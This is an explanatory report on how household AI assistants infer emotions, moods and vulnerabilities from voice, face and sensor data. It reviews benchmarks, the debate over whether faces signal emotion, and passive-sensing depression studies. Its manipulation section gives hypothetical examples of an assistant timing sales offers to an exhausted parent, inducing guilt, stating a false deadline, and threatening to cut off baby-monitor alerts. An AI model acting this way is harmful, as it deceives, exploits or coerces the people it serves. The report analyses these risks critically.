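# Inferring people's states of mind from household sensor data, and the risk of manipulation

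## What a household assistant can sense, and what it means to infer a state of mind

A household assistant is an AI system that runs on devices in the home, such as a speaker, display, camera, wearable or robot, and acts on what it senses or what people tell it. It uses data for ordinary tasks such as playing music, watching the front door and reordering coffee, but the same data also contain clues to how the people in the home feel and what they plan to do. Mental-state inference means estimating a person's emotion, mood, intention or vulnerability from data in which the person does not state it. For example, a system makes an inference if it outputs "exhausted" because someone asked for a timer in a flat, slow voice, but not if the person told it "I'm exhausted."

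Knowing whether such an inference is correct does not tell us whether it gives anybody power over the person.

### From signal to action

The microphone is a household assistant's most familiar sensor. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) traces what happens to a spoken request. The smart speaker listens for its wake word locally, then sends what follows through the home router to the provider's servers. Software there removes noise and echo, extracts features such as frequency and pitch, matches them to text, and works out which request the text contains. Engineers call that request the user's "intent", which is much narrower than an intention. When a user says "Set an alarm for five", the intent is only the request for an alarm, not the user's intention to leave the house before the family wakes.

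The provider holds recordings and transcripts, location, payment details and shopping lists, according to Edu and colleagues, who note that third-party add-ons can ask for more personal data in conversation. The assistant may also connect to heating, lights, kitchen appliances and security cameras. Cameras capture faces, posture and who is in the room. Motion sensors register when somebody crosses it, and radio sensing detects movement, and sometimes breathing, from the way a body reflects radio waves. Device logs record when devices are used, and can show, for example, that a kitchen light goes on at three every morning. Purchases and past conversations with an AI model are better evidence of a person's reasons, since people often explain themselves when they ask for help.

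Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that robots collect visual, audio and tactile data and can move around, so they can gather data beyond the range of a fixed microphone or camera.

A household assistant goes through several steps between sensing any of these signals and doing something that affects a person. If the signal is four seconds of speech, it starts as a sound wave. Software computes features from the wave, such as speaking rate, pitch range and length of pauses. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) turns the features into a label, such as "tired". The system then treats the label as a claim about a person, that this parent is exhausted tonight, and acts on it by dimming the lights, holding back a reminder or showing an offer. Each step can fail even when the others work. A cold can slow the voice. A parent may speak softly because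 a child is asleep next door, so the label fits the sound but the claim about the parent is false. Even when the claim is true, the system may act on it in a way that serves the seller better than the parent.

Inferring a state of mind from a signal such as a facial expression is less reliable than everyday experience suggests. The 2021 study *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with facial movements that were even moderately reliable and specific. Other people rated the photographs differently when they also saw the scenario. A kitchen camera can record a face and perhaps some of the situation, but it rarely captures earlier events that could explain the expression, such as a phone call.

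### Emotion, mood, intention and vulnerability

An emotion is a short reaction to something. A father who snaps because the printer has jammed ten minutes before school is angry about the printer. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything; he may simply have woken up irritable. The paper *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions* says moods can last hours or even days. Psychologists disagree about how much duration matters to the distinction. Meyers, Hu and Tamir (2025) argue in *Cognitive Reappraisal is More Effective for Regulating Emotions than Moods* that the least disputed difference is whether the feeling is about anything in particular. *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* also treats having an object as essential to emotion. In *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, Lane (2026) relies on both duration and an identifiable cause. He draws on a study that compared more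 than 100 academic definitions with written answers from 106 people and found that both converged on those two criteria.

Sensors can capture how long a feeling lasts better than what it is about. Weeks of logs can show that a low state persists, which a single clip cannot. But the object of a feeling usually lies outside the recording, and intensity does not reveal it. In Lane's example, an athlete's accumulated fatigue produces irritability as strong as a burst of anger at an official. An assistant may therefore mistake a mood for an emotion and respond to a cause that does not exist. Meyers and colleagues asked people directly, prompting 184 students six times a day for ten days to rate their recent sadness and say whether they were sad about something in particular. Rethinking the situation was associated with a later drop in sadness only when the sadness had an object, although this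 pattern disappeared after war broke out during the study.

An intention is a commitment to do something, and a person can have one without feeling much. Searches for flats, a new bank account and a question about school catchment areas may mean that someone is planning a separation, or equally that their sister is moving to town.

A vulnerability is a condition that makes a person easier to influence against their interests. Some vulnerabilities last, such as addiction or cognitive decline, and others pass, such as tiredness after a bad night's sleep or grief in the weeks after a funeral. A system that detects a lasting vulnerability once can use it for years, but it has to detect a passing one in time. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites a case of the passing kind. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents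 about the company's alleged ability to tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them.

Calling a tired person vulnerable also assumes that tiredness makes them easier to sway on the matter at hand. A tired parent may agree to anything that ends the conversation or refuse everything out of habit, and no analysis of their voice can show which they will do.

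### What counts as the right answer

Researchers score an inference by comparing it with a reference measure, called ground truth. Three measures are common for mental states. An observer's label records how a person comes across. A self-report records what the person says they feel. A clinical questionnaire or diagnosis records a pattern of symptoms, usually over weeks. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

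In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) compared speakers' ratings of their own emotions with observers' ratings, on scales of valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited). Their measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings match and 0 when they are unrelated, and it falls if one rater scores consistently higher than the other. In 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers rated themselves immediately afterwards, agreement between speakers and observers was about 0.3 for valence and slightly below zero for activation. In a second set of recordings, speakers rated themselves after watching their acted conversations, and agreement rose to 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for activation. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the rise to the later self-rating. That is plausible, since speakers watching a recording are also observing themselves,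 but the acting may also have made the feelings easier to see.

Models trained on observers' labels reproduce the gap between those labels and the speakers' own. One speech model scored 0.48 for activation in the monologues against observers' labels and 0.03 against the speakers' own. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure even if its product could detect almost nothing about how agitated anyone felt. Valence predictions matched the speakers' labels better, but their accuracy depended heavily on how much the content mattered to the speaker. One language model's scores ranged from about zero where it mattered little to 0.8 where it mattered most. The same model had also rated how much the content mattered, and the researchers checked a tenth of those ratings by hand, so the exact figures need replication. If the pattern holds, an assistant could infer a good deal about a speaker's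 feelings from a conversation about a divorce but very little from a request to switch off the lights.

Text shows a similar gap between the emotions people report and the ones others infer. In customer-service chats, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports agreement of about 0.21 between participants' own emotion labels and those of outside annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some participants reported annoyance in messages that annotators labeled neutral.

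Clinical scores also differ from momentary feelings. About half of the students in the study by Meyers and colleagues had a current diagnosis of major depression. Their typical sadness rating, estimated from the fitted model, was roughly 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 1.8 for the other students. The diagnosis is clearly related to sadness, but a detector that identified every depressed student would often be wrong if it inferred that the student was very sad right now.

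Once researchers have chosen a ground truth, they usually report precision, recall and F1. Suppose an assistant watches for exhaustion over 100 evenings, and the parent reports being exhausted on 20 of them. The assistant flags 30 evenings, and 12 of those are among the parent's 20. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 12 out of 30, or 0.40. Recall is the share of exhausted evenings that the assistant caught, 12 out of 20, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

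F1 = 2 × (0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

The harmonic mean stays low unless both numbers are reasonably high. Plain accuracy is less informative here, because a device that never flagged anything would be right on 80 evenings out of 100, while the assistant is right on 74.

Real scores can look much like this. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who had labelled their own posts with any of 28 categories. Five language models, all since superseded, averaged a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.40 against the writers' labels. (The F1 was averaged over many emotions, so it differs slightly from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.) Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer reached an F1 of 0.32, and readers from other groups 0.28. The models therefore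 did better than strangers, who were not very good at the task. The labels recorded the emotions the writers thought their posts expressed, which may not be everything they felt.

### Four ways to make an offer

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion works through reasons and evidence. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion forcibly narrows the person's options.

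These definitions build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which defines manipulative output as output that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Susser and colleagues instead define manipulation as hidden influence that targets a person's weak points. They contrast it with rational persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, such as that a belief should be true and an emotion should fit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) also covers his newer "Mistake Account", which adds the mistake of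 giving in against one's own better judgement.

Suppose a household assistant also sells a meal-kit subscription. At 9:40 p.m., a parent asks it through the kitchen speaker to add coffee to the shopping list. The assistant uses the parent's voice and device logs showing three nights of broken sleep to infer that the parent is exhausted.

The assistant could state the price, the time the kit would save and the terms for cancelling, say that it is raising the matter now because the parent sounds tired, and offer to ask again in the morning. That is rational persuasion on all three accounts. If it leaves out only the remark about tiredness and the offer to wait, the facts are still true and relevant, but the accounts begin to differ. Susser and colleagues have grounds to call it manipulation if the seller chose the moment because tired people resist less and the parent has no way of noticing.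 On Noggle's account it depends on whether the parent is led into a mistake, and on that of El-Sayed and colleagues on whether the timing exploits a bias and degrades the decision.

Another script uses guilt. The assistant mentions, truthfully, that many parents nearby now cook fresh food every evening, and leaves the parent to make the comparison. If the parent feels more guilt than a frozen pizza warrants, that guilt is a faulty emotion in Noggle's sense, and El-Sayed and colleagues would count the appeal as manipulative if it degrades the decision. The hidden-influence account has trouble classing the appeal as manipulation if the parent sees exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues answer that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a covert one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are often quite obvious and still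 seem manipulative. The objection has force here because a tired parent may see through the tactic and still lack the energy to resist it.

Or the assistant could falsely say that the discount ends at midnight. This is deception, which counts as manipulation under all three accounts. The assistant doesn't need to infer the parent's state to do this, though a rested person might be more likely to check the claim.

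Finally, it could announce that the baby monitor will stop sending alerts unless the parent subscribes. This is coercion, because the parent understands the situation perfectly and has no acceptable alternative. The threat works because the assistant controls a device the family depends on, and the parent's tiredness hardly matters. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues regarded coercion by AI as largely hypothetical but noted that advances in robotics might change what is physically possible.

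Actual sales talk would mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health evidence and also shames the client's body. An assistant tuned to increase sales might gradually come to make its offers on evenings when the person is exhausted, without anyone having planned it. Some philosophers would not call this manipulation because nobody intended it, while others would extend the term to carelessness about how an influence works. A definition based on what the influence does to a person's reasoning covers the case regardless of intent.

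### From inference to influence

Mental-state inference harms people through manipulation only if two conditions hold. First, the system must infer the person's state of mind better than chance. Second, acting on that inference must change the person's behavior, against their interests, more than the same system could without it.

The evening example shows how much of the possible gain from timing an offer is lost when inference is imperfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parent accepts one offer in ten when exhausted and one in twenty otherwise. Offers succeed 6% of the time on random evenings and 7% on the evenings the assistant flags, with its precision of 0.40. With perfect inference, they would succeed 10% of the time. So even if exhaustion doubles a person's susceptibility, a mediocre detector adds only one percentage point. A seller with millions of customers would certainly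 notice that increase, though a family might never do so.

Benchmarks, field studies with sensors and analyses of logs provide evidence about the first link because they compare inferences with some ground truth, but they do not show that anyone's choices changed. The second link needs experiments in which some people receive messages adapted to their inferred state and comparable people do not. Simulations can show a model's propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics, but measuring efficacy, meaning how far people's beliefs or actions change, requires real people. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict their success. They assess harm in the process separately from harm in the outcome because a manipulative attempt may wrong a person even if it doesn't change their beliefs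 or actions. Observation of products on sale can establish whether a device makes such inferences and acts on them. Interviews and case reports can reveal harms that no experimenter could ethically produce, but they cannot establish how common those harms are or whether an inference caused them.

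## Benchmark tests of reading emotion from faces and voices

A benchmark is a fixed set of recordings labeled by emotion, and researchers score a system by how often its output matches the labels. The labels nearly always come from observers, so a high score means that the software can reproduce the impression a person makes on strangers. El-Tawil and colleagues found that this impression can differ a great deal from what the person reports feeling.

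### From a recording to an emotion label

Older speech systems use features that engineers chose, such as pitch, energy (roughly, loudness) and timing. A classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations go with which emotion. High pitch, high energy and short pauses often go with anger, but a child excited about having just scored a goal also produces all three.

Newer systems use learned speech representations instead. Engineers take a large neural network that has already learned another task from a great deal of speech, often transcription, and reuse the numbers it computes along the way. Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Audio System One Model*, describe a system of this kind. It passes a clip through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, and condenses the network's internal values into one vector, a list of numbers that stands for the clip. A language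 model turns each possible answer, such as "angry" plus a short description, into another vector. A small trained component then computes the similarity c between the clip and each answer, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Leaving out a correction for how common each answer is, the probability of answer j is

p(j) = e^(8c_j) / Σ_k e^(8c_k)

If the similarity is 0.5 for anger, 0.4 for neutral and 0.3 for sadness, the output is 61% anger, 27% neutral and 12% sadness. Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained the system on the share of listeners who chose each emotion, so 61% is the predicted share who would choose "angry", not the chance that the speaker is angry.

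Video goes through similar steps. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) used a system that finds a face, tracks it, and turns six frames per second into vectors. Further layers combine the frames over up to a second, to help distinguish a slowly spreading smile from a twitch, then output a score for each of 30 labels. A second network scores facial movements from the Facial Action Coding System, a 1978 catalogue in which, for example, unit 4 is lowering the brow and unit 12 is pulling up the corners of the lips. These codes describe movements without interpreting them. Some systems add separate encoders (networks that turn raw input into vectors) for the body and for objects in the room.

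Multimodal models have replaced separate classifiers for face, voice and text in much of this work. In these models, an encoder for each kind of input produces vectors, an adapter converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes its answer one word-piece at a time (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*, 2026). Emotion-LLaMA, covered in the review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), joins an audio encoder and several visual encoders to Meta's LLaMA language model in this way. A developer can ask such a model any question and get an explanation with the label. The model can also use context such as a broken plate on the floor, which a face classifier would crop out. But Zhang and colleagues report that without extra training these models often do worse on emotion than on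 other multimodal tasks.

### Acted, induced and spontaneous recordings

IEMOCAP, one of the most widely used datasets, contains 10,039 utterances from ten actors in scripted and spontaneous dialogues, according to *MSF-SER* (2025). Annotators gave each utterance an emotion category and ratings on scales from 1 to 5. MELD consists of lines from the television series *Friends*, each labelled with one of six emotions or as neutral. These labels can only describe the characters' emotions, because the speakers are actors playing roles.

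For induced datasets, researchers try to make people feel the emotion. In eNTERFACE'05, people react to scripted scenarios, but they speak sentences written to express a target emotion, so the words often reveal that emotion. Cowen and colleagues instead showed people short videos of births, accidents and practical jokes, filmed their faces and asked them what they felt. Their dataset is one of the few large ones with self-reports as ground truth.

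MSP-Podcast contains spontaneous speech. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) puts one release at 151,654 utterances from more than 1,500 speakers, about 237 hours. Crowd workers choose an emotion for each clip and rate its valence, arousal (another name for activation) and dominance from 1 to 7. The majority's choice becomes the label, and the ratings are averaged. At least five people judge each clip, and the organisers of a 2025 competition excluded clips without agreement from the test set, as *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) explains. *MEDUSA* (2025), an entry in the same competition, reports about 20,000 such clips in the data. A smart speaker in a kitchen cannot exclude speech on which listeners would disagree. Podcasters also know they have an audience, so even this speech may be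 more expressive than ordinary speech at home.

*Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) lists what makes natural recordings harder than laboratory ones: background noise, a wide range of speakers and very uneven numbers of each emotion. Scores on MSP-Podcast reflect these difficulties. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested many systems on the same 3,113 clips, with eight possible emotions, and averaged F1 equally over the emotions. The best system reached about 0.40, and the best of six audio language models without extra training reached 0.31. All six also gave probabilities that were further from the listeners' votes than the same guess for every clip, based on how common each emotion is, would have been.

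### When the words and the tone disagree

A model can score well on a voice benchmark by relying on the words. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best of those six models, kept 84% of its score when Bellver-Soler and colleagues gave it only the transcripts. They then compared audio language models with their own system on 21 datasets that their system had not seen in training. On the four where the sentences reveal the emotion, the best audio language model scored 0.55 and their system scored 0.49. On the other 17, where the transcript doesn't help, the best audio language model scored 0.28 and their system scored 0.42.

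*Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tests the same weakness with 620 clips whose words point to the wrong answer and 280 whose words point to the right one. Small open models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters, correctly answered 90–99% of the clips with helpful words but only 6–33% of those with misleading words. Most of their errors were the answers the words suggested. Systems trained on related data correctly answered around 60% of the misleading clips, but always answering "negative" would have been correct for 62%.

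Those clips were chosen to be difficult. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) measured conflicts between words and voice that were already present in eNTERFACE'05, MELD and CMU-MOSEI, a collection of unscripted opinion videos. They placed each utterance's words and its sound in a shared space with three axes (valence, arousal and dominance) and measured the distance between the two points. They then used a statistical model to split the distances into a near group and a far group. Each utterance's conflict score is the probability that it belongs to the far group. The scores correlated at 0.65 with human judgments of conflict.

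The effect was clearest in OpenAI's GPT-audio on the scripted eNTERFACE sentences. Given sound and instructions for resolving conflicts, it was right on 94% of utterances where words and tone agreed and 85% of those where they conflicted. On MELD the figures were 56% and 50%. After controls for the emotion, the length of the clip and other factors, the odds of an error rose by 15–25% in the three datasets for each standard deviation of conflict. Jing and Laban attribute this to the difficulty of combining two channels, but on the opinion videos the odds rose just as much when GPT-audio had only the transcript, which fits that explanation poorly. Two other model families showed no effect on those videos. Simple classifiers trained on the same three measures did better on conflicting utterances than on the rest, so the conflict itself contains usable information.

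These tests suggest that a household assistant built on a general language model would often miss that somebody who says "no, it's fine, thanks" in a flat voice is not fine. This protects people less than it may seem to, because a developer could add a small component like the one Bellver-Soler and colleagues built, which answers 20 questions about a clip in 13 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card.

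### When part of the person is missing

Home cameras often show only the back of a head, a dark room or a face partly hidden by a mug. Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, built the MIME benchmark to imitate such conditions. Its 2,000 clips come from social media and four earlier video collections, and are balanced across happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear, surprise and neutral. Some clips are complete, while others lack sound or picture, or show a slightly or severely degraded face, with or without sound.

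All seven models had an overall F1 below 50 out of 100, from 26 for GPT-5.4 nano to 47 for Gemini 3.1 Flash. Jia and colleagues emphasise that when facial details were degraded, removing the sound cost Gemini 12.5 points and Qwen3.5-27B 16 points. The full results, as F1 weighted by how common each emotion is, give a less tidy picture:

| Model | Details degraded, with sound | Details degraded, no sound | Face severely degraded, with sound | Face severely degraded, no sound |
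|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 49.8 | 37.3 | 50.1 | 47.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 48.3 | 38.0 | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.8 | 30.8 | 40.8 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.3 | 32.3 | 38.8 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.8 | 22.0 | 34.7 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.7 | 16.3 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 16.5 | 16.6 | 25.2 | 33.5 |

With a severely degraded face, six of the seven models did better without sound. Complete clips were no easier. The best score on them was 48, and Gemini did worse on them than on clips that lacked only sound. The conditions appear to use different clips, so some of these gaps probably reflect how hard the clips were. MIME is good evidence that these models are mediocre at naming one of seven emotions in short videos, but weak evidence about how much a missing microphone or a hidden face affects their scores.

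Some emotions were much harder to recognise than others. Doubao recognised 69% of the happy clips, but no model recognised more than 21% of the disgusted ones. Jia and colleagues also had the models describe the cues they found before naming an emotion, and concluded that models are better at detecting cues than at interpreting them. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 6.7 out of 10 for detecting cues and 5.3 for interpreting them. Qwen3.5-Plus generated these scores itself, but its scores on 173 samples closely matched those of three human experts.

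### Results from stronger models

Most of the models in MIME were small or fast versions. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos. It separates expressed emotion, which a person in the video shows, from evoked emotion, which the video produces in viewers. Evoked emotion matters at home because a device that identifies what is on the television may be able to infer how viewers feel without observing them.

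Guessing would score 40% on the main set of questions. Given video without sound, GPT-5.4 scored 62% on expressed emotion and 58% on evoked emotion, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58% and 55%. Qwen3.5-VL-9B, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer, slightly outscored GPT-5.4 on expressed emotion. Questions about a single video were easier, and GPT-5.4 correctly answered 70% of those about expressed emotion. No model scored above 55% on questions that required comparing two videos. GPT-5.4 also scored highest at naming emotions in its own words, but it had helped draft the labels that people later checked, which may have given it an advantage.

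Some low scores in this field result from how researchers prompt the models. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits on which four psychology experts had rated 40 emotions. The benchmark's creators had concluded that vision-language models were on average hardly better than guessing. Their standard prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to invent 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero with that prompt and 0.43 with another, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

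Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven open models a yes-or-no question about each emotion and recorded the probability each model assigned to "yes" instead of a written answer. On the five emotions where the experts agreed most, the models' average agreement with an expert rose from 0.43 to 0.55, compared with 0.47 between two experts. Every model agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did, although only one clearly beat the average of three experts. The method needs some expert ratings to set its scale, and it helped only a little on real photographs of posed expressions.

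Software is therefore about as good as a single trained observer at rating faces in portraits, at least for those five emotions. Over all 40 emotions, agreement between two experts was only 0.20. Better models may not score much higher than that, because a still face often doesn't show clearly what the person is feeling.

### Do faces signal emotions at all?

The best-known objection to emotion recognition is that this limit lies in faces, not in the software. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined what it calls the common view, that a scowl shows anger, a smile shows happiness, and so on. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

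They count a scowl as a diagnostic sign of anger only if angry people usually scowl (reliability), people seldom scowl when they are not angry (specificity), and both hold across situations and cultures (generalisability).

On reliability, they find that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that this varies greatly between people and occasions. For example, someone angry at an official who is blocking their way may smile because that is more likely to get them past.

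They find that facial movements have low specificity, since the same movements accompany different emotions and often no emotion. People also scowl when they concentrate, so a system that used a camera above a desk to detect anger would often mislabel people who were concentrating.

Researchers have not studied the effects of context and culture enough to support a general rule, and existing work on small-scale societies weighs against one. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, for example, found little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania read emotions from faces in the way the common view predicts.

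Barrett and colleagues argue that people's everyday success at reading each other does not refute this, because observers do not infer emotions from facial movements consistently enough either. They conclude that facial movements carry information but are not enough on their own to identify an emotion.

An invented example shows how a sign can be informative without being diagnostic. Suppose a man is angry 5% of the time, scowls in 30% of his angry moments and scowls in 5% of the others. The probability that he is angry when he scowls is

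(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.24

Anger is almost five times as likely once a scowl is observed, but a system that labels the scowling person "angry" will still be wrong three times out of four.

Defenders of basic emotions, in the tradition of the psychologist Paul Ekman, accept the variation but explain it differently. They hold that each emotion has a core expression, which social rules, self-control and local "dialects" then modify. They see the smile at the official as hiding anger, while Barrett and colleagues count it as one of the ways people express anger. The disagreement matters for the theory of emotion, but on either account the camera records a smile when the person is angry.

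Cowen, Dacher Keltner and other colleagues ran a more direct test using 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 videos. A statistical model predicted the average American's feelings about a video from one American's facial reaction with a correlation of 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. In Japan the correlation was 0.14. When the researchers averaged many people's reactions to the same video, the correlation approached 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. They conclude that faces express at least 12 kinds of feeling in largely the same ways in both countries.

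There are reasons to discount these figures a little. Participants were told to use their faces expressively, and only 61 people took the Japanese survey. The paper lists Cowen's affiliation as Hume AI, a company that has sold software designed to respond to a speaker's tone. But the low correlations for single recordings may understate what a face reveals about that person's feelings, because the target was the average feeling about each video, and people felt differently about the same video. Cowen and colleagues say they cannot determine how accurate individual predictions are because they do not know how reliable the self-reports were.

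The two sides are closer on practical questions than their theories suggest. Cowen and colleagues write that their findings do not support the idea that facial movements are diagnostic of emotional states, and Barrett and colleagues never denied that expressions predict emotion better than chance. The newer study adds that averaging over many people recovers much of the information about emotion that is lost in any one face.

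### What this means for devices at home

The objection is decisive against products that infer a specific emotion from a face and treat the inference as fact. A robot that tells a woman she is jealous after seeing one expression lacks adequate evidence, as does a nursery camera that sends parents a daily chart of their toddler's guilt. A larger model would not fix either product if the face does not contain the necessary information.

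A claim to detect that somebody is upset is much easier to defend than a claim to detect whether they are angry, frightened or ashamed, because it does not require each emotion to have its own expression. It can also draw on a shaking voice, a slammed door and the person's words as well as their face. Current systems are also better at this task. The system of Bellver-Soler and colleagues agreed with listeners at 0.67 for arousal and 0.74 for valence, where 1 is a perfect match. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the valence ratings of the open model Qwen3-Omni correlated at 0.77 with human ratings of the people on screen. Both results are comparisons with observers' judgments, so a claim that a device detects distress still needs to be tested against self-reports from people at home.

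A device can also look for changes in a person's usual behaviour. If a man who usually jokes with his smart speaker has answered in single words since Monday, the assistant can detect this without a theory of facial expression. It may still misidentify the cause, and recognising depression from weeks of such data is a separate problem with a different ground truth.

Emotion readings are most reliable when averaged over many homes. A television maker with cameras in a million living rooms could measure fairly well which scenes or advertisements amuse or bore people, even though its reading of any one viewer would be poor. Averaging one person's reactions over a long time would reduce random noise, but if that person habitually smiles when angry, more recordings of smiles will not reveal the anger unless the person sometimes says what they feel.

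### Who gets misread

The same study by Cowen and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that errors affect some groups more than others. When a model fitted to American faces was applied to Japanese ones, its output had almost no correlation (0.01) with what Japanese viewers felt. A model fitted to Japanese faces and applied to American ones had a correlation of 0.54. Japanese participants made many of the same movements less intensely, and expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe. When the researchers subtracted each country's average intensity and divided by its typical spread, the American model's correlation in Japan rose to 0.67. The same correction made almost no difference among North American and European countries, so a company that tested its product only there would not have discovered the problem.

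In this case, a device calibrated to American expressions would tend to read Japanese faces as showing little feeling. It could plausibly make a similar error with people who have Parkinson's disease, which stiffens the face, or with anyone who is undemonstrative. A household assistant could correct for this by comparing each person with their own past behaviour, much as Cowen and colleagues did for countries, but it would have to store a long record of how each family member normally looks and sounds.

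A country's average also hides differences among its people, and the recent benchmarks reveal little about them. Jia and colleagues break down their main results by emotion and by missing input, but not by age or gender. A system with an overall F1 of 47 could therefore work tolerably for a couple in their thirties and hardly at all for the grandfather who lives with them.

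## Field studies of mood and depression from passive sensors

Passive sensing gives a device weeks of evidence about someone's state, compared with a few seconds from a clip of their face or voice. Researchers record when people sleep, how far they travel and how often they unlock their phones, without asking them to do anything. They then test whether a model can estimate from these records how the same people answer a mental-health questionnaire.

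### How the studies work

Participants typically install an app that logs location, movement, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, and many also wear a fitness band. They fill in a questionnaire at regular intervals. On the PHQ-9, they rate how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them over the past two weeks, each from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Studies with weekly questionnaires often use the shorter PHQ-4, which has two questions on depression and two on anxiety, with each pair scored from 0 to 6.

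The researchers summarize the sensor data from the days before each questionnaire as features such as average sleep, time at home and number of places visited. They then train a model to predict the questionnaire scores from these features and measure its errors on data not used in training.

A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on where the test data come from. Predicting later weeks for the same people is usually easier than predicting scores for other people in the same study, and predicting scores in a different study with different phones is harder still. *PULSE* (2026), which applies passive sensing to cancer survivors, argues for treating these tests separately instead of looking for a single accuracy figure. If some of a person's weeks are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model can look accurate without detecting anything about mood, because it can learn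 to recognise that person's habits and repeat their usual score.

### From StudentLife to tests on new groups

StudentLife, a 2014 study of students at Dartmouth College, found that patterns in phone data correlated with depression, stress and grades. Other researchers soon reported links between depressive symptoms and movements recorded by GPS. These were mostly correlations within a single small group of participants, and some years passed before anyone systematically tested whether models built on them worked for other people.

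The best-known test is GLOBEM, which compared 18 algorithms on four datasets. According to *PULSE*, many of the results were near chance when a model trained on one dataset had to detect depression in another. The public GLOBEM data are not very diverse. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports that they cover 497 undergraduates at the University of Washington, with an average age of 19, who carried phones and wore Fitbits in yearly rounds from 2018 to 2021. A depression model trained on one year's students could therefore fail when applied to the next year's. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Müller and colleagues in which GPS-based prediction did much worse in a large, varied sample than in a small student one.

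### Why new people are hard

Suppose Anna sleeps six hours when well and five when depressed, and Ben sleeps eight and a half when well and seven and a half when depressed. A model that has learned to flag anyone sleeping under seven hours will flag Anna even when she is well and will miss Ben's depression. A model that compares each person's sleep with their own past sleep can detect the one-hour drop in both.

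A simple equation shows why. Let a person's average sleep over two weeks be

x = a + b·m + e

where a is their usual sleep, m is how depressed they are, b is how much depression changes their sleep, and e is chance variation. Subtracting one two-week average from another for the same person removes a. With invented numbers, suppose usual sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 hour, chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 hours, and depression shortens sleep by half an hour. Between people, the half hour has to stand out against a spread of √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04 hours, so the effect is about 0.5 standard deviations. Within one person the spread is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 hours, and the effect is about 1.2.

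However, subtraction does not remove b, which can differ in size and even in direction. Some people, for example, sleep more when they are depressed. The meaning of a behaviour also depends on circumstances. Ji and colleagues cite one study in which the link between phone use and anxiety depended on where people used their phones and changed from year to year. Another study they cite found mostly small, non-significant links within individuals between phone or social-media use and later depression.

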